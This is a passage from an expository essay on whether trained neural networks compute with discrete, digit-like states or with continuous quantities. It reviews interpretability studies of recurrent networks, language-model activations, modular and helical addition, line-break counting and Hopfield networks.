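Here y*₁,ᵢ and y*₂,ᵢ are the correct outputs when continuation i follows each of the two sequences. N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences. At each step, the untrained network multiplies the distance between hidden states by G, which is less than 1. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design.

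The equation on the left means that states merge only if no continuation requires different answers. The inequality means that merging also requires enough data, small enough initial weights and long enough sequences. For example, suppose G is 0.1. Two sequences of three symbols have 255 continuations within the ten-symbol limit. These include the empty continuation, so n is 0, and the right-hand side is 255 × 10³, or 255,000. Two sequences of eight symbols have only seven continuations, but their right-hand side is 7 × 10⁸, or 700 million. The longer pair can therefore merge when the shorter pair does not.

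The experimental results matched the model. In all, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and the two states in every pair led to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Merging began only above a certain sequence length. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the merging was not a side effect of the whole space shrinking.

Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from 50% (chance) to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. With less data or larger initial weights, the networks fitted their training data just as well but kept the tree. A network's task, design and training score therefore don't show whether it has a small set of reusable states.

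Even the successful network had far more states than it needed, because many pairs of states that could have merged did not, especially those for short sequences. Hopcroft's algorithm, which combines states that produce the same outputs for every future input, reduced the automaton to the two states in the table. So "even" and "odd" were each a type with several physical forms, much as a range of voltages can all count as 0.

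The 1% threshold doesn't establish whether merged states are identical or merely close. The long test sequences help show how much this matters, because a difference that grew by only 0.1% with each symbol would be about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 symbols. Either the merged states were identical, or the network kept any differences that could affect its output from growing. This is close to what the robust mapping test requires.

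Van Rossem and Saxe found similar patterns on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states, and in a network with a different activation function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Adding an abrupt jump to the output function made the results noisier but did not change the pattern.

But when van Rossem and Saxe trained a transformer on subtraction modulo 96, which works like subtraction on a clock with 96 hours, its hidden states did not clearly merge. The patterns of attention between its tokens did seem to split and then merge, but this depended on the distance at which they counted two patterns as one. With a much larger distance, they counted a single state throughout training, and with a much smaller one, they counted every possible state. The result is therefore weak evidence that transformers form states in the same way.

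### The Tomita languages

Merrill and Tsilivis had already found merging in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022). They used the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven test languages from 1982. Each is a set of strings of *a*'s and *b*'s that a small automaton can recognize, such as all strings without three *a*'s in a row, or all strings with an even number of each letter.

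Merrill and Tsilivis trained recurrent networks with 100 tanh units to classify whether a string belongs to a language. They then ran each network on 300 short strings and arranged the results in a tree. They merged two states if the network classified both the same way and the cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors was above 0.99, so the vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Finally, they removed redundant states with Hopcroft's algorithm. This always produced the correct automaton for six of the languages. For the seventh, it did so in three of five runs, and the extracted automata were 99.62% accurate on average.

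The threshold made a large difference. For the language made up of repetitions of *ab*, lowering it to 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A threshold of 0.99 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states.

All the networks reached perfect accuracy after one or two passes through the training data, but further training still made their states easier to extract. For one of the harder languages, Merrill and Tsilivis needed far fewer strings to recover the automaton after 20 passes than after two. For six of the languages, the number of states before the final clean-up also tended to fall, though with some sharp temporary rises.

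Their tentative explanation is saturation. As training continues, the weights grow and push tanh units towards their extreme values, −1 and 1. If every unit were at an extreme, the network could have only finitely many hidden states.

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) builds on the method by using recurrent networks to construct transducers, which are automata that write an output string as they read an input string. The paper presents its results as support for the claim that recurrent networks organize their hidden states much like finite automata. It also reports that attempts to infer automata from transformers have had mixed success, and that it is unclear whether transformers can reliably learn this kind of language.

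### Tasks that no finite automaton can solve

Parity and the Tomita languages are small tasks, chosen because finite automata can solve them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk uses, a finite automaton can recognize a language exactly when the possible beginnings of strings fall into finitely many groups of equivalents. Two beginnings are equivalent if, whatever ending is added to both, the resulting strings are either both in the language or both outside it.

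Recognizing strings with an even number of 1s takes two states, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. Other languages need more, such as the strings with some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. Adding *bb* to *aa* gives a valid string, while adding it to *aaa* does not, so *aa* and *aaa* must lead to different states. The same is true of any two different numbers of *a*'s, so no finite number of states is enough.

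Merrill and Tsilivis cite work showing that simple recurrent networks do not learn to count in this way, while long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a more complicated recurrent design, do. An automaton extracted from an LSTM may therefore only approximate what the network does. This would not show that the LSTM is analog, because an ordinary digital computer can also keep counting by adding digits until it runs out of memory.

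Predicting text is a far larger task than any of these, so a more practical question about a language model is whether it pushes its activations towards standard values as it runs.

### Signal restoration

The logic gates described earlier push a slightly wrong value back to a standard one, which engineers call signal restoration. The University of Washington's *Paradigms underlying digital computation* attributes restoration to two properties of transistors, gain and nonlinearity. Gain makes small changes in the input produce larger changes in the output. Nonlinearity allows this amplification in the middle of the range while the response near the standard values stays almost flat.

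One simple formula with both properties replaces a value x with 3x² − 2x³ at each step, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.028 and then 0.002. A value of 0.4 becomes 0.352, then 0.284, and eventually approaches 0, while 0.6 becomes 0.648, then 0.716, and approaches 1. After many steps, a graph of the final value against the starting value is flat near 0 and 1 and rises steeply around 0.5, and more steps make that rise steeper.

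In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the activations for the last word after the model's first layer, and replaced them with a series of mixtures, from entirely the first prompt's activations to entirely the second's. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They call the ranges of activations where the output barely changed stable regions.

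Training produces these regions. In untrained models the output changed almost linearly, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. The regions are also large. A path between two prompts usually crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign along it. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found flat areas in Gemma-2-9B.

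Between two similar prompts, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output instead changed almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that both prompts lie in one stable region. But if that region were a digit, moving within it should have almost no effect on the output, and here the output changed roughly in proportion to each small move. The graphs show change only as a fraction of the total, so the total may have been small, but they do not show the model discarding the difference between mist and dust.

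The way the regions arise more closely resembles a chain of logic gates. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each layer of GPT-2 Large, an older language model, flattened the flat areas further and sharpened the jump. Holding the outputs of the feedforward networks constant along the path made the flat areas disappear, while doing the same to attention had little effect. The feedforward networks contain the activation functions applied to each token's vector, so nonlinearity seems to play a similar role here and in a transistor.

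Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped these regions in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle and measured where the next few layers pushed neighbouring points apart or drew them together. Real activations, taken from ordinary text, sat in basins, areas where the layers drew points together. A ridge, where the layers pushed points apart, usually separated two real activations. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher ridge than an artificial pair 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model. Artificial activations also behaved more like real ones as they passed through further layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

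Finlayson and colleagues then tested whether the basins affect what a model writes. Adding a fixed vector to the activations for English text can make Llama continue in Chinese. On web text, adding the vector at the best single strength produced a Chinese token 74.8% of the time. Adjusting the strength each time, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, raised this to 77.9%. The basins therefore affect the output, but using a single strength worked almost as well. They also expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, which may vary smoothly.

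### Whether the regions are digits

A flat area around an activation does not by itself show that a model is restoring a digit. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a more specific effect, in which a model responds more readily to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two. Researchers commonly assume that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap slightly, and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A model that corrects for this noise should show this effect.

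Researchers measured how far they had to push activations in six models before the output changed substantially. To find candidate feature directions, they compared pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They summarized the results with an exponent p. When p is 2, the model responds equally to single directions and mixtures, and when p is higher, it responds more strongly to single directions. Random directions gave values close to 2, while the candidate directions in Gemma-2-9B had a median of 2.3.

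That difference is real but small. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture of them has to go about 5% further than a push along either one alone. If each feature had its own independent threshold, as switches do, the mixture would have to go 41% further. The true features may have higher values of p, because the directions researchers can find only approximate them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the flat areas might reflect something other than error correction, such as a more general robustness or a mechanism that returns stray activations to a continuous surface where normal activations lie. That mechanism would remove some errors, but the model would still use continuous values along the surface.

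Activations that are close together are also not necessarily digits of the same type. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) reports that the prompts "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" produce nearly identical activations at layer 24 of Llama 3.1. The two questions need different answers, so either the small remaining difference matters or later layers recover the details from other tokens. If the difference matters, the two activations are not digits of the same type.

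None of these studies lists a language model's regions or tabulates how the model moves between them from one token to the next, which researchers can do for the parity network. The studies show that language models remove some small variations, as the digital view requires, but they don't show that a finite set of types remains.

### Forcing activations into a codebook

Another approach is to make a network use discrete states and measure how much performance it loses. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added a codebook, which is a fixed list of vectors called codes, at each of many points in a transformer. At each point, the network replaces its activation vector with the sum of the *k* codes most similar to it. This removes any variation too small to change which codes are chosen. Tamkin and colleagues then trained the network further so that it could adapt to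 the codebooks.

The test used sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The table shows how often the transformer generated valid transitions.

| Location of codebooks | Codes used at once (*k*) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.39% |
| Attention and feedforward | 1 | 63.65% |
| Attention and feedforward | 16 | 91.53% |
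| Attention and feedforward | 128 | 95.82% |

In the network that used one code at a time in both places, some codes stood for particular states of the machine. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced such codes in the feedforward layers with codes for another state, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. A claim about digits requires this kind of intervention, but this network produced valid transitions only 63.65% of the time.

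The more accurate version used 128 codes at once from each codebook of 20,000, which allows more than 10³³⁴ combinations per codebook. That is finite but far too many to list, so an explanation would have to be in terms of individual codes and how they combine, rather than a table of whole states.

The method also worked on ordinary text. A model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token of Wikipedia articles correctly 50.5% of the time without codebooks, and 48.5% of the time with the best-performing codebook version. Transformers can therefore keep most of their accuracy with discrete internal states. Because Tamkin and colleagues imposed those states, the result does not show that ordinary training produces them. Accuracy may have fallen because the codebooks removed graded differences that the original model used.

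## Evidence that trained networks compute with continuous quantities

For a few tasks, researchers have worked out which graded differences a trained network uses. The best understood task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12.

### Addition by rotation

One way to add 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock is with angles. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.

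A network can represent each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of its angle. Two identities then give the point for the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For angles of 210 and 240 degrees, the cosine of the sum is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine of the sum is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees.

To read off the answer, the network scores every candidate. If the candidate's angle is z, its score is

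cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

Here the number 3 has a score of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 have scores of 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, has a score of −1. The network outputs the number with the highest score.

If a disturbance moves the sum from 90 to 104 degrees, the answer is still 3, which scores 0.970 against 0.961 for 4. At 106 degrees those two scores swap. Any error under 15 degrees, half the gap between adjacent hours, leaves the answer unchanged. Only the readout is discrete, and nothing in the continuous process before it removes errors. If both inputs are 8 degrees too far round, the sum is off by 16 degrees and the answer is 4.

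Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs, and it got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. By then it was placing every number on each of five circles. Moving from one number to the next covered 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others.

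Using several circles makes the readout much less sensitive to small errors. On one circle with 113 positions, the right answer scores 1 and the next-highest score is 0.998, so an error of 1.6 degrees can change the result. But each circle puts different numbers next to each other. If the scores from all five circles are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and no other number gets more than 2.6.

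Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output scores made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced its error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of its 512 hidden units with formulas made of sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change.

Small changes in a network's design can produce a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe networks that average the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, as do 1 and 2. The midpoint of the first pair lies at 225 degrees and that of the second at 45 degrees, so both are on the same line through the centre. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 3 are on this line too. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can identify the answer from the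 line nearest the midpoint.

This "pizza" method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Extra circles help here too. A trained pizza network was right 32.8% of the time when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% of the time when they kept three.

Later work found rotation in other tasks. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), transformers learn modular multiplication by turning it into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

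These networks easily pass two of the five tests for digital computation, since one rule covers every pair of numbers and the parts have clear functions. They do poorly on the test of order, because 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 give the same result. The two tests about types of state are harder to apply, because a network that receives only 113 different numbers puts only 113 points on each circle, and a defender of the digital view can call each point a digit.

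This works fairly well for the clock method, in which every pair with the same sum should arrive at the same point. In the pizza method, the midpoint for 7 and 8 is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the circle, while the midpoint for 12 and 3 is only 0.71 of the way. Both pairs add up to 3 on a 12-hour clock, but the network gives the right answer a higher score for the first pair. The difference disappears only when the highest-scoring answer is selected. Even for the clock method, a digital description amounts to a table of 12,769 sums, while a few formulas for rotation explain all of them.

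On Maley's definition, an analog quantity steadily increases or decreases with what it represents, as an hour hand's angle does until it starts again. The angles on Nanda and colleagues' circles mostly don't do this. On the first circle, for example, the number 1 is at 45 degrees and the number 9 is at 41. The angle does grow with the remainder of 14 times the number, but the network's task was to add the numbers themselves. As representations of those numbers, the angles are graded but not analog in Maley's sense.

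### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

In each model, the hidden state for a number was close to a combination of one straight line and four circles. As the number rises, the state moves along the line and around the circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalized helix. A position on it has nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle.

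To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 5 instead of 40 + 5. They then replaced the hidden state for that number with the state the helix formula predicts for the correct number, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. The table compares this increase with those from other replacements, using the best layer for each.

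| Replacement for the hidden state | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's own state for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix (line and four circles) | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The state's main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in the number | 3.09 |

The helix recovered about 86% of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the effect depends on the order of the numbers. Removing the helix from the hidden state harmed the model about as much as removing the whole state.

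In GPT-J, attention brings the helices for the two numbers together at the end of the prompt. Feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the helices with the same identities as the small transformers, but they could not isolate that step. The helix also explains less for other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5 and rounding down, where the main directions of variation worked better.

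A defender of the digital view can also cite these results. On the circle with a period of 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share one position, so that position represents their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix to decimal notation. They found that GPT-J's line is too noisy for accurate addition, and conjecture that models use circles for the same reason that people prefer digits to slide rules. The numbers 62 and 63 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with a period of 100, but 36, 72 and 180 degrees apart on the circles with periods of 10, 5 and 2.

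Adding on these circles still differs from adding in columns. For 63 + 58, the circle with a period of 10 gives 1 and the circle with a period of 100 gives 21. Nothing is carried between them, because the larger circle represents both of the last two digits, not just the 2. The best digital description would be a device that stores each number as its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. If a state fell between two positions, such a device would push it back to one of them, as logic gates do with voltages. Kantamneni and Tegmark leave to future work the question of whether language models correct errors in addition.

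Token order matters more here than in modular addition because the models also use the helix for subtraction. There is also a general rule, although GPT-J breaks it in about a fifth of cases. The representation is partly analog by Maley's definition. The distance along the line is analog because it grows with the number, and the angle on the largest circle is also analog for numbers up to 99. The angles on the three smaller circles are not analog because they return to their starting points too often.

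### Counting characters along a curve

Text in emails, code and scanned documents often has a maximum line width. A model that continues such text has to predict where each line will break, although it receives tokens rather than characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

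Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 positions far enough apart, whereas a curve can fit them into a small space.

A curve also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. The model represents the line width on a second, similar curve. Certain attention operations rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This produces a strong response when the line is nearly full. One operation alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several with different offsets can. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

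Gurnee and colleagues tested a model on a line of 42 characters with a limit of 50, where the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. When they replaced the part of the hidden state in a six-dimensional subspace with its average for another character count, this changed whether the model broke the line. Removing that subspace had a large effect only where a line break came next.

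The researchers could also make the model miscount. They inserted the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, into ordinary prose. Some of the attention operations that normally attend only to the last line break then also attended to the string, and the model got worse at predicting line breaks. On the mechanistic account, this is a miscomputation by parts whose function is to count.

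The 150 counts are poor candidates for digits. A classifier that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from the hidden state had a typical error of 5 characters, so the model does not clearly separate neighbouring counts. The researchers also found ten features along the curve, which a defender of the digital view might treat as the digits instead. These features are active over overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and the researchers describe the features and the curve as two views of one object. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

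If the features were digits, however, each would have to be either on or off. Knowing only that those two are both on places the count somewhere between 45 and 55, which is often too imprecise to decide whether a word will fit. There are finitely many features, but they reproduce the curve closely only if one also uses how strongly each is active, which is a graded quantity.

This is the strongest case here for analog computation in Maley's sense. The position along the curve advances with the count, and the model operates on that position when it rotates one curve against another. Maley's definition allows for a resolution, which here would be several characters. Applying the definition requires treating a position on a curve as a single quantity. The count can be read almost as well from a single direction, which explains 98.5% of its variation, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that this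 doesn't show the model uses that direction.

### Beliefs as points in a continuous space

Much of what a language model has to infer is uncertain, and probabilities vary continuously. For example, a source might repeatedly produce a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know which of the three positions comes next and can only assign a probability to each.

| Text so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random |
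|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In all three rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rows still differ in what they imply for later digits, so a good predictor has to keep them apart. The source is a small hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. After each token, an ideal reader updates the probability of each state *j* by the rule

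new P(j) ∝ Σᵢ old P(i) × P(this token and a move to j | i)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call such a set of probabilities a belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. An ideal reader's beliefs about which hidden state the process is in form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They then looked for the plane in the network's 64-dimensional activations that best matched these beliefs, and found the same fractal there. It also appeared on data they had not used to find the plane. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the pattern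 collapsed to a point.

A second process, which produces two random digits and then a third that depends on both, has only 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues found these states too, spread over several layers, and distances between the network's states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95). So the same kind of network can give different results on the first test, for finitely many types, depending on the process that generates its training data.

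The 36 states are good candidates for digits, because order matters and a table can list every transition. Treating Mess3's beliefs as digits would require rounding them. Rounding each probability to the nearest percent gives 5,151 possible points in the triangle, but the update rule explains the transitions between them better than a table would. Under Maley's definition, both processes have analog representations, because in each the state's extent along some direction grows with the probability of a hidden state. This holds whether there are 36 beliefs or infinitely many.

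These experiments show that researchers can read beliefs from hidden states, but not that the network uses them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested for use by inserting a different belief into a language model's hidden state. This changed the model's recommendations, while inserting a random vector barely did. In the upper layers, researchers could still read the belief, but inserting a different one no longer changed its recommendations.

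*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tests whether intermediate hidden states have intermediate effects, as an analog representation requires. The researchers gave the language model Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about 100 numbers its predictions matched the curve's mean and spread. The hidden states for means from 300 to 700 lay on a curved path. Moving a state along this path shifted the predicted mean and largely preserved the spread, so intermediate positions did have intermediate effects. Moving it in a straight line from 300 towards 700 also shifted the mean, but made the spread far too wide around 500. Because the researchers moved states in the last layer, the result mainly concerns how the model turns its final state into a prediction.

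For ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states, so the evidence is weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the mixture of features predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Steering gave further support in only one of those five, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

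Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token there was a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring one. A smaller transformer then learned from the text alone. A linear readout of its hidden states identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal reader who knew how the text was made. The readout also explained about half the variation in the ideal reader's beliefs (R² = 0.49).

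Much of this may come from simply recognizing each direction's effect on the text. A transformer trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.41. The networks differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight directions. Only the first network placed them in a ring in the right order, and that order fitted its hidden states better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

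The defender could use the eight directions of Jerpelea's variable as digits, which is more natural than rounding the probabilities. After enough tokens in one direction, the ideal belief is close to certainty, and a network that tracks it would be near one of eight standard states. Just after a switch, the evidence is mixed and the belief lies between those states. If the network's predictions depend on exactly where it lies between them, the network is using continuous probabilities to infer which of the eight digits is correct.

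## How the timing of updates fixes what counts as a state

A computer's memory cell passes through voltages that are not digits each time it switches. In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini argues that the computer still has well-defined digits because its components are synchronized. The cell switches only during set intervals, when its voltage has no effect on the rest of the machine. The voltages that do have an effect therefore fall into two types.

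Piccinini concludes that without synchronization there would be no well-defined digits, and so no complex computations. If this is right, identifying a machine's states requires knowing both its voltages and when other components read them.

Timing also keeps the digits of one string together. Suppose Piccinini's four-bit adder receives 0111 and 0001 (7 and 1). The rightmost pair of digits produces a carry, which causes a carry in the second column, which causes another in the third. A column's output doesn't include the incoming carry until that carry arrives.

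| Carries that have arrived | Output | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0110 | 6 |
| One | 0100 | 4 |
| Two | 0000 | 0 |
| Three | 1000 | 8 |

Every row consists of proper digits, so checking the voltages would not reveal that the first three answers are wrong. Designers usually prevent such errors with a clock, a signal that alternates at a fixed rate and sets when components read their inputs. The time between readings must be longer than the slowest chain of carries takes to finish.

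When digits arrive one after another, timing even determines how many there are. A wire that stays high for six nanoseconds carries the string 111 if the next component reads it every two nanoseconds, and 11 if it reads every three. Different observers also recorded the rotating point described earlier differently, but here the component reading the wire is part of the machine, and what it reads changes what the machine does next.

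### Two units and one weight

A trained network's weights can leave out part of what determines its computation, though researchers often treat them as a complete description. One example is a network of two units, each with the value +1 or −1, joined in both directions by a weight of 1. When a unit updates, it takes the sign of its weighted input, so it copies the other unit.

In a synchronous update, both units change together, each using the other's old value. In an asynchronous update, one unit changes at a time and the next one uses the new value. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that the two schemes generally produce different behaviour. Starting from (+1, −1), the small network does the following:

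| Update | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units together | (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) |
| In turn, unit 1 first | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| In turn, unit 2 first | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |

If the starting values are the input and the settled values are the output, the network computes a different function in each row. It returns its second input if unit 1 updates first, and its first input if unit 2 updates first. With synchronous updates, it never settles if the inputs differ, so those inputs have no output.

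The timing of updates also changes the number of lasting states. A synchronous update swaps the two values, so all four starting points remain distinct and the network can store two bits. Updating one unit at a time merges the four starting points into two, so the network can store only one bit. Extracting an automaton from this network would give a different result for each kind of update.

The weights still rule out many transitions. For example, no order of updates can turn (+1, +1) into (−1, −1). The order can affect the long-run result only if the connections form a loop. In a feedforward network with a fixed input, the first layer settles, then the second, and so on, so the final activations are the same under any order that keeps updating every unit.

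The two-unit network behaves differently under each update schedule, unlike the gate that can be called either AND or OR, which behaves the same way under both descriptions. On the mechanistic account, the schedule is part of how the parts are organized, so the weights alone describe only part of the mechanism. If the unit that updates first is chosen at random, the network follows a general rule only if the order of updates counts as a further input, like the random number used to choose a token.

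### Hopfield networks

The two-unit network is the smallest example of the model of memory that Hopfield proposed in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). Each unit is all-or-none and updates at random times. Hopfield rejected a shared clock because there was no evidence of one in the brain and because delays in nerve signals would make one useless.

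Storing a pattern of +1s and −1s adds 1 to the weight between two units if their values in the pattern agree, and subtracts 1 if they differ. Storing (+1, +1) therefore gives the weight of 1 in the example. That weight also stores the reverse pattern, (−1, −1), because the units agree there too.

A network that starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern tends to repair it. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five patterns, the network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time when five or fewer units started with the wrong value. This is signal restoration applied to a whole pattern, so the stored patterns are better candidates for digits than most hidden states in a trained network.

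The proof that the network settles uses a quantity called energy. With thresholds of zero, it is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the value of unit *i*, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units *i* and *j*, and the sum covers all pairs of different units in both orders. If only unit *i* changes, from sᵢ to sᵢ′, the energy changes by

ΔE = −(sᵢ′ − sᵢ) hᵢ

where hᵢ is the unit's weighted input. A unit changes only to match the sign of hᵢ, so the energy falls with every change. It cannot fall forever, because the network has finitely many states.

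Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, sets out the limits of the proof. The weight between two units must be the same in both directions, and only one unit may change at a time. The network may also settle in a state that nobody stored. In the two-unit network the energy is −s₁s₂, which is 1 when the units differ and −1 when they agree. If the units differ, either one could lower the energy by changing alone. When both change together, each responds to the other's old value, so they still differ and the energy stays at 1.

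*Multidimensional Hopfield Networks for clustering* (2023) proves that a generalized kind of Hopfield network, updated synchronously and with weights equal in both directions, always ends either in a stable state or in a cycle of two states. The proof imitates the synchronous network with an asynchronous one made of two halves, each containing a copy of every unit. Units take input only from the other half, so those within a half can update in any order. The asynchronous network needs both copies because one half has to keep the old values while the other works out the new ones, and the halves have to take turns updating.

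Asynchronous updating alone does not guarantee that a network settles. Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, checked the convergence proof by computer and found that textbooks leave out the condition that the order of updates must be fair, which roughly means that no unit goes forever without an update. They also checked a three-unit network outside Hopfield's class, with connections that run in only one direction. It settles with every unit at zero under one order and oscillates forever under another. Both orders are asynchronous, so one has to specify the order itself to say what such a network computes.

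### Recalling a sequence

A network can recall one fixed pattern with either kind of update, but recalling a series is harder. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (Gökmen, Fruchart and colleagues, 2026) studies Hopfield networks whose weights push the network from each pattern towards the next. The weights between two neurons differ by direction, so the energy proof does not apply.

With synchronous updates, every unit takes pattern 1 as input and switches to its value in pattern 2, and the whole network then moves on to pattern 3. With asynchronous updates, some units change before others. When half of them have reached pattern 2, the rest receive equal pushes towards patterns 2 and 3. The network's state becomes a mixture of patterns and eventually resembles none of them.

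Gökmen and colleagues restored the order without a clock by adding a second population of units. The first population now has symmetric weights, which hold it at its current pattern. The second population takes that pattern as input, moves towards the next one, and pushes the first population towards it. The network runs through the series if this push is strong enough, and stays at one pattern if it is weak. The authors compare the effect to inertia because the second population retains a trace of the network's earlier patterns.

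They also built the design on a chip whose analog circuits imitate spiking neurons in continuous time, with 256 neurons in each population. The chip stored pictures of the numerals 1 to 4, and after a brief pulse in the shape of a 4, it went through them in order. A network can therefore step through a finite set of states in a fixed order without a shared clock.

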